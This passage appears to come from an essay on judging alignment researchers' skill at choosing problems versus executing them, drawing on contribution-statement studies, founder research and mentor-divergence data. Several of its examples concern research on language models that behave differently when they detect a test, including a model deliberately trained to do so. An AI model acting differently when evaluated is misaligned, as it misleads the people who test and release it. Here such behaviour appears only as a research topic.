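*Investigation* means performing experiments or collecting data, which is plainly execution. Software, formal analysis, data curation and validation are also execution. So is methodology, which means developing or designing the method, although it may take more ingenuity than thinking of the question did. Supervision is ambiguous, because some supervisors supply the question and others only advise on it. CRediT also lets authors state their degree of contribution, which Dublin Core, a group that maintains standards for describing documents,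 lists as lead, equal or supporting. "Conceptualization (lead)" is much better evidence that someone chose the problem than "Conceptualization" alone.

Most research on contribution statements uses papers from the open-access publisher PLOS, which has long required them. Before 2016 its journals used five main categories, one of which, "conceived and designed the experiments", combined having the idea with working out the design. In *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023), Li, Zhang and Larivière compared 122,170 *PLOS ONE* papers that used the old categories with 76,295 that used CRediT. They matched conceptualization to "conceived and designed" and investigation to "performed the experiments". Authors assigned conceptualization in nearly the same pattern as the old category across team sizes and positions in the author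 list, though to slightly fewer people.

Findings about the old category therefore probably apply to conceptualization too. But the similarity also suggests that authors use the new word almost as loosely as the old phrase, so a researcher credited with conceptualization may have designed the experiments for someone else's question.

### Who gets credit for conceiving a project

Senior researchers tend to get more of the credit for ideas. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues) examined 87,002 PLOS papers. Authors who conceived and designed the experiments had published their first paper an average of 13.2 years earlier, compared with 6.8 years for those who performed them. An author with only one task had most likely performed the experiments.

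First authors did more than 82 percent of the five main tasks, and last authors did between 60 and 68 percent, depending on the field. Since first authors do nearly everything, most of them are also credited with conceiving the work. That credit therefore does little to distinguish a student who came up with the question from one who was given it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, called everyone who "conceived and designed the experiments" a thought leader. They collected 162,613 PLOS papers and dropped those whose contribution statements they could not parse and those in which every author did every task, which left 151,803. On average, 54 percent of a paper's authors were thought leaders by this definition. Among papers with two authors, 5,651 credited both as thought leaders and 1,905 credited only one. These figures understate how often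 authors share the credit, because they leave out the papers in which everyone did everything.

Their summary statistics imply about 3.3 thought leaders per paper. If exactly one thought leader on each paper brought the question, about 30 percent of the credits for conceiving go to the person who brought it. Someone with ten such credits might have brought the question to three of the projects, or to none.

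The number of people who share the credit is also a poor indicator of the problem's quality. Zhao and colleagues found that citations peaked when about 70 percent of a paper's authors were thought leaders, but adding this share to their statistical model increased the explained variation in citations only from 15.30 to 15.32 percent.

Credit held by only one person is more informative because it is less common. *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) classified contributors to 138,787 PLOS papers by whether they shared their tasks. Most shared all of them. Those who did all their tasks alone tended to be either supervising team leaders or people who had made a marginal, specialised contribution.

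A person's role also depends on the team. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) used 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They classed conceiving research and writing the paper as conceptual work, and performing experiments and analysing data as technical work. They then compared the roles of 21,373 scientists who had published both with teams in a single city and with teams spread over several. These scientists helped conceive the research 63 percent of the time in single-city teams and 51 percent of the time in dispersed ones. How often they performed experiments barely changed, from 42 to 43 percent.

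Junior and senior members of dispersed teams were also less likely to develop ideas together. In single-city teams, two authors conceived the research together about 34 percent of the time, however much their citation counts differed. In dispersed teams, the figure fell from 33 percent for authors with equal counts to 23 percent for those whose counts differed most. A junior researcher whose mentors all lived in other cities may therefore have had few chances to help choose a problem. The comparison is observational, and scientists may join distant teams because those teams need a technical specialist. Either way, a series of technical credits may reflect the researcher's situation more than their ability.

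These studies mostly cover biomedical work. About three quarters of the papers Zhao and colleagues studied came from clinical medicine and biomedical research, and about 2 percent from mathematics. Larivière and colleagues found that about a quarter of authors in mathematics and physics had done all five tasks, compared with 10 percent or less in the two medical fields. They suspect that in physics this partly reflects a custom of sharing credit equally. In alignment teams with a similar custom, a credit for conceiving the work would be even weaker evidence of who chose the problem.

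### How credits go wrong

Some people are listed as authors out of courtesy. Larivière and colleagues cite analyses that found honorary authors, who made no substantial contribution, on 18 to 19 percent of sampled biomedical papers, and ghost authors, who contributed substantially but weren't listed, on 8 to 11 percent. *And the credit goes to …* found that both practices are also widespread among social scientists. Contribution statements don't necessarily solve the problem. In the orthopaedic survey, 67 percent of respondents agreed that such statements fail to prevent honorary authorship.

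Solen and colleagues asked 21 visualization and HCI researchers to describe who had done what on a recent paper. They observed that authors easily forget a colleague's role by the end of a project. Students may also feel pressure to credit their advisers with more roles, and one participant said that "ultimately, advisors have the final say." An adviser's influence can also favour the student, as one participant wanted contribution statements to make clear that students "are not just executing ideas". Most participants came through one researcher's network, so the survey can show what goes wrong but not how often.

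Some people may get less credit than they deserve. In Li and colleagues' data, women made up 43 percent of the authors credited with investigation and 37 percent of those credited with conceptualization. The gap may reflect how teams divided the work, how they divided the credit, or both. In a survey covered by Physics Today's *Women in science face authorship disputes more often than men*, more than 23 percent of women and about 18 percent of men said they had received less credit than they deserved. If credit was divided unfairly, an evaluator who treats a missing conceptualization credit as proof that someone else chose the problem will repeat the unfairness.

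The timing of the statement creates a different bias, because authors usually write it after they know how the project turned out. Several people may have reason to remember suggesting a project that succeeded, while few will claim to have suggested one that failed. Suppose a researcher and a mentor chose eight problems together, all of ordinary value, and luck alone made some projects go better than others. If the researcher later claims the better four, those four will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the ordinary level, which is more than the 0.5 advantage assumed earlier for a good chooser. The researcher need not be dishonest, since people can selectively remember suggesting the projects that went well.

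Many problems also have no single originator. Solen and colleagues write in their contribution statement that their work "grew out of a conversation" between two of them, one of whom then developed and ran the study. If one person complains about a confusing result and another says somebody should find out whether it is general, both can honestly say the project was their idea. "Negotiated" is the right label for both unless an earlier record shows that one of them had already settled on the question.

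### Traces with a date

A record written before the results came in is better evidence of who chose the problem than a credit written afterwards, because nobody knew then whether the idea was worth claiming. Such records take longer to find than an author list.

Acknowledgements are the quickest to check. Authors seldom use them to credit ideas. *Dissecting the gender divide* (2025), which compares the roles of authors with those of people thanked in acknowledgements, notes that the people thanked are not typically credited with conceptualization. A line thanking someone for suggesting the question is therefore valuable evidence, but its absence means little. Acknowledgements also name mentors, programmes and grants, which the evaluator can look into next.

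The next place to look is the mentor's earlier papers, especially the closing paragraphs on future work. If the mentor described the same question a year before the student arrived, the student probably received it or picked it from a list. If the project is unlike anything the lab had done, and the student continues it after leaving, the student more likely brought it. Neither inference is certain. The mentor's "future work" may have come from an earlier conversation with the same student, and someone with no ties to the mentor can choose a question from a published list on their own.

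A funder's call for proposals can show how much choice the applicants had. A call for work on interpretability leaves the problem almost entirely open, while a call for tests of one monitoring method on three named models practically assigns it. The grant application is better evidence than the call because it contains the question the applicants proposed. If the mentor won the grant before the student joined and the application states the student's question, the mentor almost certainly assigned the project.

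The strongest written evidence is usually a proposal or forum post that the researcher wrote before meeting the mentor. It rules out that mentor as the source of the question, unless the researcher took it from the mentor's published work. A proposal that compares several questions is better still, because it shows which alternatives the researcher considered and why they rejected them. The evaluator should check whether the researcher later edited the post and how many other ideas they posted, since someone who publishes forty ideas in a year will probably have one that resembles a later success. If a researcher's company keeps its research plans private, a lack of posts is not evidence either way.

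A repository's log can date a change of direction because it records who submitted each change and when. It may show, for example, that a researcher began testing the odd pattern two weeks before the supervisor's memo proposing it. The log is a poor guide to who had the original idea, because that person may never have submitted any code. Records of collaborative writing have the same gap. *Open collaborative writing with Manubot*, on a tool for writing papers through GitHub, describes projects that keep a separate table of contributors who submitted no text.

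Asking the people involved takes the most effort but may be the only way to settle who chose the problem. Questions about events work better than questions about credit. An evaluator can ask the researcher what else they could have worked on at the time, who first mentioned the question, and what the mentor wanted to change. The evaluator can then put the same questions to the mentor separately, and ask both for the earliest document they have. This much effort makes sense only for the few projects where the answer could change the decision. An employer hiring someone to carry out planned experiments can stop much earlier.

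### A contribution statement, line by line

The following statement is invented. The researcher under assessment is L.K., and O.B. was her mentor.

| Line of the statement | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "L.K. and O.B. conceived the project." | No label yet. Shared credit is compatible with all four. |
| "The question came from a list O.B. circulated in January." | Picked from a list. The evaluator should ask to see the list. |
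| "L.K. designed the tests, wrote the code and ran the experiments." | Execution by L.K. |
| "P.S. suggested the control condition." | Execution by P.S., since the question was already settled. |
| "After the pilot, L.K. proposed explaining one model's odd behaviour instead, and O.B. agreed." | A self-chosen change of direction, if messages or code from that time confirm it. If O.B. reshaped the proposal, the label is negotiated. |
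| "O.B. supervised the work and obtained funding." | No label. The grant application may show whether the original question predates L.K. |
| "All authors discussed the results and edited the paper." | Nothing about who chose the problem. |

The project therefore gets two labels, "picked from a list" at the start and "self-chosen" after the pilot. The fifth line is the best evidence of L.K.'s problem choice, but a standard CRediT statement would omit it and list only "Conceptualization: L.K., O.B."

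## Signs of good problem choice

Once an evaluator has labelled the projects, the self-chosen ones can show how well the researcher chooses problems. A strong executor can get a good paper out of a mediocre question, so the evaluator needs to look beyond the papers' quality for features that good choosers show more often than people who are only good at execution.

A sign's weight depends on how many times more common it is among good choosers than among other strong executors. Suppose 60 percent of good choosers have entered some topic early, and 20 percent of other strong executors have. Early entry then triples the odds that someone is a good chooser, which raises a 50 percent chance to 75 percent. If the figures were 60 and 50 percent, the chance would rise only to about 55 percent. Nobody has measured these frequencies in alignment, so an evaluator has to estimate them by asking how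 someone who only executes well could show the same sign.

### Reasons written down before the result

People who choose problems well can usually explain before they start why a question deserves the effort. Good executors can write excellent plans, but a plan doesn't explain why the question matters. For example, a researcher might study whether ten models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. "We will run three sets of prompts on each model and compare the scores" is a plan. A reason would be that companies rely on test scores when they decide whether to release a model, that the scores are misleading if models behave better when tested, and that nobody knows how large the difference is.

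The evaluator can check such reasons against what happened. If the paper mattered because companies changed their release tests, the researcher foresaw what the work was good for. If it mattered because other groups used the prompts for an unrelated purpose, the researcher was partly lucky. A failed project can also have been a good choice, for instance if the reasons were sound but the only company with a suitable model withdrew access halfway through.

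An evaluator can also judge problem choice from a researcher's forecasts, if the researcher writes down a probability of success for each project. One forecast shows very little, but after ten or so, the evaluator can check whether projects rated at 70 percent succeeded more often than those rated at 30 percent.

A researcher's written reasons for choosing a problem can mislead. Applicants tailor their reasons to the funder, and a skilled writer can make a weak question sound urgent. The argument may also have come from a mentor. Some reasons are so vague that they fit any outcome, such as the hope that a project will "shed light on deception". Researchers also naturally show people the proposals for projects that worked. An evaluator can avoid this selection by asking for every proposal from a given year, including those that led to no results.

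### Entry before the topic was popular

Researchers who get their problems from others tend to reach a topic late, because mentors and funders seldom suggest it before it becomes popular. Someone who was working on it two years before then probably had their own reason for choosing it.

A researcher who publishes first may have seen the problem's importance early, or may have started at the same time as everyone else and worked faster, so the evaluator should go by the date the work began. Fast execution alone could explain a two-month lead at publication, but not a two-year lead.

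Early entry can also come from trying many topics. If one new topic in twenty becomes popular, a researcher who dabbles in twenty new topics has a 64 percent chance of being early to at least one that becomes popular. The evaluator needs to know how many other topics the researcher entered and how much work went into each. Inside information can also lead to early entry. An employee of a leading company may know what the next models can do a year before outsiders, and will lose that advantage on leaving.

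Popularity is also an imperfect measure of a topic's worth, and early papers get cited partly because they are early. If later authors copy references from existing papers, as in Simkin's model, a poor early paper can get more citations than a better later one.

### Comparison with work begun on the same topic in the same year

Good timing could also be either skill or luck for people who start companies, and the data on them are better. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) studied 8,753 founders of companies backed by venture capital. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30 percent chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 22 percent for founders who had failed before and 21 percent for first-time founders.

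To find out what successful founders were good at, Gompers and colleagues compared each company with others founded in the same industry and year. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, but only 18 percent of those founded in 1985 did. Founders who succeeded with a 1985 company had therefore overcome worse odds than those who had entered at a better time, in 1983. Gompers and colleagues call the part of success that industry and year predict "market timing skill" and the rest managerial skill. They excluded each repeat founder's own first company from the average it was compared with, because its success would otherwise have raised that average.

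The same method can divide the credit for a research paper. Suppose an evaluator scores papers from 0 to 100. The field averages 40, papers begun on the same topic in the same year average 55, and the researcher's paper scores 70. The researcher's lead over the field is then the sum of two gaps:

70 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (70 − 55) = 15 + 15

The first 15 points go to choice because people who picked that topic that year tended to do well, and the other 15 go to execution because the researcher did better than the rest of that group. If a mentor assigned the problem, the mentor gets the points for choice.

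Founders' timing and managerial skill at their first company both predicted success at their second. Those whose first company was in an industry and year at the 75th percentile of success rates had a 30.5 percent chance of succeeding with their second, compared with 23.7 percent at the 25th percentile. The corresponding figures for managerial skill were 30.5 and 23.4 percent. Founders with good timing the first time also tended to have good timing the second time, which would be surprising if timing were only luck. But founders who had outperformed companies in the same industry and year were no more likely to pick a good industry and year next time. If research is similar, a record of outstanding execution on popular topics is weak evidence of how well someone will choose their next topic.

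The evidence that timing skill persists is weaker than it first looks. When Gompers and colleagues controlled for both industry and year, the relation between founders' first and later timing shrank from 0.17 to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They infer that persistent timing was concentrated in particular industries and years, mainly in the internet and biotechnology. This is a severe test, because the controls remove most of the differences in success rates that good timing could exploit. Still, more than half of the later companies were in the same industry as the founder's first, so some founders may have benefited twice from one boom. Similarly, an alignment researcher who entered a growing topic once and stayed for five papers has made one good choice of topic rather than five.

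Founders who timed one company well also tended to outperform their industry peers with the next. Gompers and colleagues think this is most likely because a reputation for good timing attracts better engineers, suppliers and customers. A researcher known for picking good topics may similarly attract the best collaborators, whose work then makes the researcher look better at execution.

Gompers and colleagues acknowledge that what they call managerial skill may include the quality of the business idea. In research, the 15 points for execution likewise include the choice of a particular question within the topic, so the split between choice and execution depends on how narrowly the evaluator defines the topic. If the evaluator narrows it from "deceptive behaviour in language models" to "whether models detect tests", where papers begun that year average 65, the same paper gets 25 points for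 choice and 5 for execution. Trying both definitions can show whether the conclusion about the researcher holds under each.

Alignment topics often have so few papers that a topic's average score is uncertain. If four other papers began on the topic that year, and scores have a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of 10. A 15-point gap between the topic's average and the field's could easily be chance. Luck in the researcher's own project also gets counted as execution, so a single paper is weak evidence of either skill.

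The method fails for someone who created the topic. Nobody else began work on it that year, so there is no average to compare with. If the evaluator uses the broader parent topic instead, and it averages 45, the founder gets 5 points for choice and 25 for execution, although choice probably contributed more. Comparing the founder with people who joined later doesn't solve the problem, because they came after the founder had shown that the topic was worth entering, and they may have used the founder's tools.

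### Quality that persists after leaving a strong mentor

A researcher who only executed a strong mentor's ideas will usually do worse after leaving, while one who chooses problems well depends less on the mentor. The most informative move is to a position where the researcher sets their own direction, because someone who joins another strong laboratory can again be given good problems to work on.

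A researcher's first papers after a move can mislead, since they often come from problems chosen before it. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) describes how Rosenfeld, after starting a tenure-track job, published several more papers with his doctoral adviser, mostly leftovers or extensions of his doctorate. His department chair reprimanded him, saying this could harm his career.

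Rosenfeld and Maksimov then looked at 3,401 computer scientists who had published for at least five years after their doctorates. Those who stopped publishing with their advisers almost immediately averaged 2,311 citations after five years. Those who kept up a high rate of collaboration averaged 1,622, although their advisers were somewhat more successful by two of the three measures. Ending the collaboration may not have caused the difference, because those who stopped had already written fewer of their doctoral papers with their advisers (49 percent, compared with 69 percent) and may have been more capable or more independent from the start. A graduate can also stop writing papers with an adviser but keep working on the adviser's questions.

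Reputation is another reason why quality may persist. In the study of founders, those starting their first company had a 20.9 percent chance of success with a more experienced investor and 14.3 percent with a less experienced one. For founders who had succeeded before, the investor's experience hardly mattered (32.2 and 31.6 percent). Gompers and colleagues note that this would happen if those founders were more skilled, but also if their reputation brought in the resources that an experienced investor would otherwise have provided. Likewise, a researcher who continues to do well after leaving a famous laboratory may be benefiting from skill or reputation. A decline is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have lost computing power and colleagues along with the mentor's advice.

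To see how far researchers move from their mentors' topics, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, analysed over 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair they drew a network of both people's papers and linked any two papers that a later paper had cited together. The distance between two papers is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Topic divergence is the average distance between the mentee's papers and the mentor's:

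*L* = (sum of the distances between every mentee paper and every mentor paper) / (number of such pairs)

For example, if a mentee and a mentor have two papers each, and the four distances are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the divergence is 2. If no path connects two papers, Xing and colleagues use the longest distance found elsewhere in the network.

In all three fields, long-term citation impact was highest for mentees at a moderate distance from their mentors and lower for those who stayed very close or moved very far away. Citation networks can distort distances between topics, so Xing and colleagues repeated the analysis using the similarity of papers' titles and abstracts, and found the same pattern. They call it an independence paradox because independence helps, but too much of it appears to reduce impact.

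Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, where the mentor had published most, and secondary ones. Mentees got the smallest share of their impact from their mentors' primary topics. Those who were in the top fifth by citations and eventually overtook their mentors had their early impact in secondary topics, and later gained more from new topics of their own. A student who turns a mentor's secondary topic into a major subject may have seen something in it that the mentor did not, which would be good evidence of problem choice. Another possible explanation is that the mentor's primary topics were already crowded with the mentor's own highly cited papers.

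Mentees who continued to write many papers with their mentors after the first five years had lower impact in chemistry and neuroscience. In physics, heavy collaboration with the mentor during the first five years was associated with lower impact. Mentees who shared more of their mentor's other collaborators had higher impact in all three fields, so not every continued tie to the old laboratory is a sign of dependence.

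Moving to a new topic can also lower the impact of the papers that follow. Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), measured how far each paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Papers that departed further tended to have less impact. They found this penalty across science and in patents, and it had grown over five decades. Xing and colleagues suggest that this penalty and reduced access to the mentor's network and resources help explain why mentees who moved very far from their mentors' research had less impact.

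Both studies are correlational, and neither is about alignment. Hill and colleagues found a penalty even after unexpected events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes it less likely that the penalty arises only because researchers change topic when their work is going badly. Xing and colleagues controlled for other factors only in their analysis of mentees with careers of at least 30 years, which leaves out anyone who diverged early and then left science. If many did so, large divergence is riskier than the curve suggests. Their full statistical models, which also include productivity and the mentor's citations, explain only 16 to 20 percent of the variation in impact.

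An evaluator can therefore treat moderate divergence as a weak sign of good choice, but should not count a modest first paper after a big move as a sign of bad choice. Alignment researchers often arrive from physics, mathematics or other parts of machine learning, and their first alignment papers may do worse than their old work even if moving was the right decision.

### Projects dropped early for stated reasons

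Strong executors can finish almost anything, including projects that no longer deserve it. Good choosers are more likely to notice that a project has become a poor use of time and stop. Suppose one idea in four is worth 10 units and the others are worth 2. A one-month pilot shows which kind an idea is, and finishing the project takes five more months. Over three years, two researchers with equal skill at execution might do the following:

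| | Finishes every project | Drops weak ideas after the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 6 | 16 |
| Papers finished | 6 | 4 |
| Average worth per paper | 4 | 10 |
| Total worth | 24 | 40 |

A researcher who uses pilots to find and drop weak ideas publishes fewer papers but produces much more of value. Pilot results can be misleading, which makes this advantage smaller in practice. The researcher may look less productive on a CV, and someone who hears about twelve abandoned projects may conclude that they lack follow-through.

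A poor executor can also abandon a project because the code never worked, and later describe this as good judgment. A note written at the time can help distinguish the two. "The difference between tested and untested behaviour is too small to affect any release decision" is a reason to drop the question. "We couldn't get the models to run" might also be a reason, but it could equally describe a failure of execution that a more capable colleague would have fixed. The best evidence is a stopping rule that the researcher wrote before the pilot and then followed.

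Later work by others can show whether the researcher was right to drop a project. If another group took up the idea with similar resources and got an important result, the researcher probably gave up too soon. If several groups ran into the obstacle the researcher had described, the decision looks right. Most abandoned ideas are never tried again, however, and a researcher who drops sixteen projects and finishes none hasn't shown that they can choose good ones.

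### Problems that other people carried out

If a researcher also carried out the projects they chose, their execution affects how those projects turned out. An evaluator can get around this by holding the chooser fixed and varying the executor. With *C* for the advantage from problem choice and *E* for the advantage from execution, as before, the average log impact when one person proposes problems to several others is

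*C* of the proposer + average *E* of the executors + average luck

The proposer's *C* is the same in every project, while the executors differ and luck partly averages out across them. If the projects go well regardless of who does the work, the proposer's choices are a likely reason.

The executors may all have been excellent, so it is better to compare each of them with their own usual results. Suppose four mentees each did one project on a question from the same mentor, as well as several projects on questions from elsewhere:

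| Mentee | Score on the mentor's question | Average score on other projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Ben | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Chloe | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Dev | 62 | 52 | 10 |

Ben's project scored only 55, but it still counts in the mentor's favour because Ben usually scores 50. On average, the mentees scored 10 points above their usual scores on the mentor's question. Subtracting each person's usual score removes most of the effect of the mentor attracting strong students. It does not remove the effect of experience, so if the other projects all came earlier, some of the 10 points may reflect what the mentees had learned since.

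Good projects by several of a researcher's mentees are ambiguous evidence of good problem choice, because mentors usually help with execution too. The researcher may have suggested controls, found bugs or paid for computing time. Good work by strangers on problems the researcher published is clearer evidence, since the researcher gave them no help beyond the question. If mentees do well with the researcher's questions but others who try them make no progress, the researcher's main strength may be supervision.

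When strangers solve problems that a researcher proposed, it can be hard to tell how much credit the researcher's problem choice deserves. People who pick from a published list use their own judgment and tend to take the problems that suit them. A researcher who publishes a hundred problems will probably see a few of them solved. Some problems are so obvious that several groups had already started on them. The evaluator should ask how many problems the researcher proposed, how many anyone took up, and whether the people who solved them say the proposal influenced their work. For mentors, the evaluator should similarly count all the mentees, because three good projects out of four are much stronger evidence than three out of thirty.

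A mentor's reputation may help the mentees' papers get attention. Xing and colleagues found that mentees of highly cited mentors had higher long-term impact, even after controlling for topic divergence and the mentees' productivity. Reading the papers and judging their questions is therefore safer than comparing citations.

Early-career researchers seldom have mentees or published lists of problems, so an evaluator can't infer anything from the absence of these signs. But an early-career researcher may have made a suggestion at a group meeting that a colleague turned into a good paper. Because the colleague did the execution, this is evidence of the researcher's problem choice, though one or two such cases are weak evidence given how much luck affects any single project.

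### Whether success favours easy problems

Most of these signs rely at some point on a judgment that a project went well. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a reason to distrust that judgment. He compares the field to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on and avoid the hard ones that could decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

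Alignment research can drift toward easier problems without anyone intending it. Work on an easier problem produces results that others can see and understand. Those results attract funding, jobs and newcomers, who learn what alignment research is from the people already succeeding at it. Someone who spends the same years on a harder problem may have nothing to show. Suppose 50 researchers work on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and only those with a visible result can continue after each round of funding. If easy problems yield a visible result 60 percent of the time and hard problems 10 percent, then on average 30 researchers on easy problems and 5 on hard ones remain after the first round, and 18 and 0.5 after the second.

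If Wentworth is right, a record can show problem choices that are excellent by the field's standards but poor for preventing a disaster. The same-topic, same-year comparison would not reveal this, because it counts choosing a topic on which papers score well as a good choice, even if reviewers favor that topic because it is easy. Early entry and problems that strangers complete have the same weakness as signs of good choice, because easy problems become popular sooner and are more likely to get finished.

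Defenders of tractable problems have good replies. Hamming argued that a problem is not yet important if nobody has a way to attack it. On a problem where nobody can recognise progress, a researcher may also go wrong for years without finding out, and will have little chance to develop better judgment. Work on easier problems also produces methods and tools that later work on the hard ones may need. Some defenders add that people will not have to solve the hardest problems alone if they can make the next generation of AI systems trustworthy enough to help.

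These replies justify some tractable work, but they don't show that any given project leads towards the hard problems. Researchers who had drifted towards easy problems could sincerely make the same arguments. Wentworth's argument is also open to doubt, because it depends on knowing which problems are the bottlenecks, and alignment researchers disagree about that. Someone who expects AI to fail in a different way may agree with him that certain problems are hard but not that they are central.

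The disagreement also depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 units, while solving an easy one is worth 5 and has a 60 percent chance of success. The easy problem has an expected worth of 3 units, so the hard one is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 3 percent. One sensible person could easily put that chance at 1 percent and another at 5 percent.

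An evaluator can find out whether the researcher has thought about this dispute, but cannot settle it. A researcher who chose a tractable problem well should be able to say which harder problem it might help with, by what steps, and what result would show that it doesn't help. One who chose a hard problem should be able to describe a way to begin and what progress would look like after a year.

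## Signs of good execution, and how AI assistance changes them

Work on assigned problems gives the clearest evidence of execution, though it reveals little about how well someone chooses problems. The researcher deserves no credit or blame for the question, so an evaluator can compare them with others who had similar questions, time and computing power.

The comparison also removes some of the luck. When luck had a standard deviation of 1 per project, it took 16 projects to detect an advantage of 0.5. Suppose the question contributes luck with a standard deviation of 0.8, since some questions turn out to have no clear answer, and everything else in the project contributes 0.6. (Independent sources of luck combine as √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.) People who work on the same question share its luck, so comparing one of them with the group's average leaves only the 0.6. Setting 0.5 = 2 × 0.6/√*n* gives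 about six projects instead of 16, provided each group is large enough for a reliable average.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a hiring test at Anthropic that came close to this ideal. From early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates received the same program for the same simulated chip and had four hours, later two, to make it run faster. Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight, to reduce the effect of bad luck. An early candidate who scored far above the rest joined the company and soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their CVs. The account covers only people Anthropic hired, so it can't show how many good engineers the test missed.

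Alignment projects are seldom this uniform. The closest case is a group of trainees who take research questions from the same mentor in the same months, but one may still get far more help than another. When MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, some said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who execute well only under close supervision. An evaluator should therefore ask how often the mentor and trainee met, and which of them found the mistakes.

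### What good execution looks like

Controls and baselines are the easiest signs to check from a paper alone. A control rules out another explanation for the result. For example, a researcher studying whether models behave differently when they detect a test may have test prompts that are also longer and more formal than ordinary ones. A researcher who executes well adds prompts that are just as long and formal but give no hint of a test.

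A baseline is a simpler method that a new one has to beat, and the comparison between them has to be fair. Suppose a researcher tries 40 settings of a new method and only one of the baseline. If the settings make no real difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 40 will still score about 4 points above average. A careful researcher tries the same number of settings for both methods and measures the final scores on fresh data.

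When other groups replicate a result with their own code and on other models, that is strong evidence of careful work. Rerunning the original code shows much less, mainly that the files are complete and produced the published numbers. An evaluator can now have an AI system do this for most of a candidate's papers with little effort. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the results in CORE-Bench, a test that supplies the code and data behind published papers, in 2024, and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. If a rerun fails, it is worth asking why, although the cause may be outdated software.

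Code that strangers use has passed a test the researcher didn't control. Regular use by people who could easily switch is better evidence than a high download count, which may only mean the topic is popular. Bug reports are useful too, because they show how the researcher responded when the code was wrong.

Speed is a sign of good execution only when the quality of the work is equal. Someone who finishes in three months what takes others six may be twice as good, or may have skipped the controls. The evaluator also needs to know when the work began and how many people helped.

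A convincing negative result takes particular care, because a broken experiment can also show no effect. Suppose a researcher reports that a model misbehaves about half the time whether or not it detects a test. With 100 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a 10-point effect. With 2,000 of each, the margin is about 3 points. The researcher should also run the experiment on a model deliberately trained to behave differently under test. If the experiment detects the difference there, the negative result on the original model is stronger evidence that any difference is small.

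Rescuing a stalled project is good evidence of execution skill because the question, and often the code and equipment, stay the same while the researcher changes. If a project made no progress for six months and a new researcher found the fault in two weeks, execution is the likely reason. However, people tend to hand projects over at their lowest point, when some would have recovered anyway, and the new researcher can learn from the predecessor's failed attempts. If the new researcher saved the project by changing the question, part of the credit belongs to problem choice.

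### Whether execution is easier to identify

In the 2024 interviews for MATS, yams and colleagues concluded that Iterators are easier to identify than Connectors. They wrote that if two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better Iterator, and that if two people get the same score on a timed coding test, the faster one is stronger.

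Paper counts are a poor measure unless the evaluator knows how the papers came about. Someone with twelve papers in teams of six has the same share of authorship as someone with four papers in teams of two, which is two papers' worth. One paper can take ten times as much work as another of equal quality, and a researcher whose supervisor assigns easy problems will finish more of them. The evaluator also still has to judge whether the papers are of equal quality, which is the hardest part of the job. Counts of code contributions have the same weakness, because a programmer can submit one change as ten small ones.

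The programme's own data cast doubt on the coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis published outside the programme's website, covers three groups of applicants who took a test from the company CodeSignal. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted one had the higher score 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with the overall rating, and −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 with the rating for research execution.

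The test could still be useful despite these figures. Mentors rated only people who got in, and selection can hide a real relation between coding skill and performance, just as it can hide one between execution and problem choice at a selective laboratory. The analysis also used scores rather than completion times, so it didn't directly test the claim about speed.

Paper counts may do better than coding tests. MATS (2026), which summarizes the same series of analyses, calls publication record the most consistent signal across groups. But everything in the applications combined explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the group. The ratings also didn't distinguish well between different strengths, since a single factor for overall quality accounted for 60 to 70 percent of their variation. Mentors who liked a trainee tended to rate everything about them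 highly, so a high mark for execution may partly reflect good ideas or a likeable personality.

The 2024 interviewees were probably still right that execution is easier to identify than problem choice. Execution produces experiments and code that an expert can inspect, and a few weeks of work provide many examples. But inspecting them takes time, and the quick measures the interviewees suggested are much weaker evidence.

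### How one skill can look like the other

A skilled engineer can make an ordinary problem look well chosen. Suppose a supervisor asks for a study of whether sarcastic prompts make models less cautious. The result is dull, but the engineer builds a testing tool so fast and reliable that thirty other groups adopt it. The paper gets hundreds of citations, and a few years later the question looks well chosen. The evaluator can check by reading a sample of the citing papers. If nearly all of them use the tool and ignore the finding, the success came from execution. If the engineer had written beforehand that the field needed such a tool, and had picked the sarcasm study as a way to build it, they would deserve credit for problem choice as well.

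Weak execution can hide a good choice of problem. A researcher might be the first to ask whether models behave differently under test, but use too few prompts and report no effect, which makes the idea look like a failure. Two years later, another group runs the experiment properly and finds a large effect, showing that the question was good and the first experiment was too small. Often the researcher never gets the experiment to work, so there is no paper at all. An employer who considers only people with several finished papers will miss most researchers who choose well but execute poorly, some of whom would do very well working with a good engineer.

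### What coding agents change

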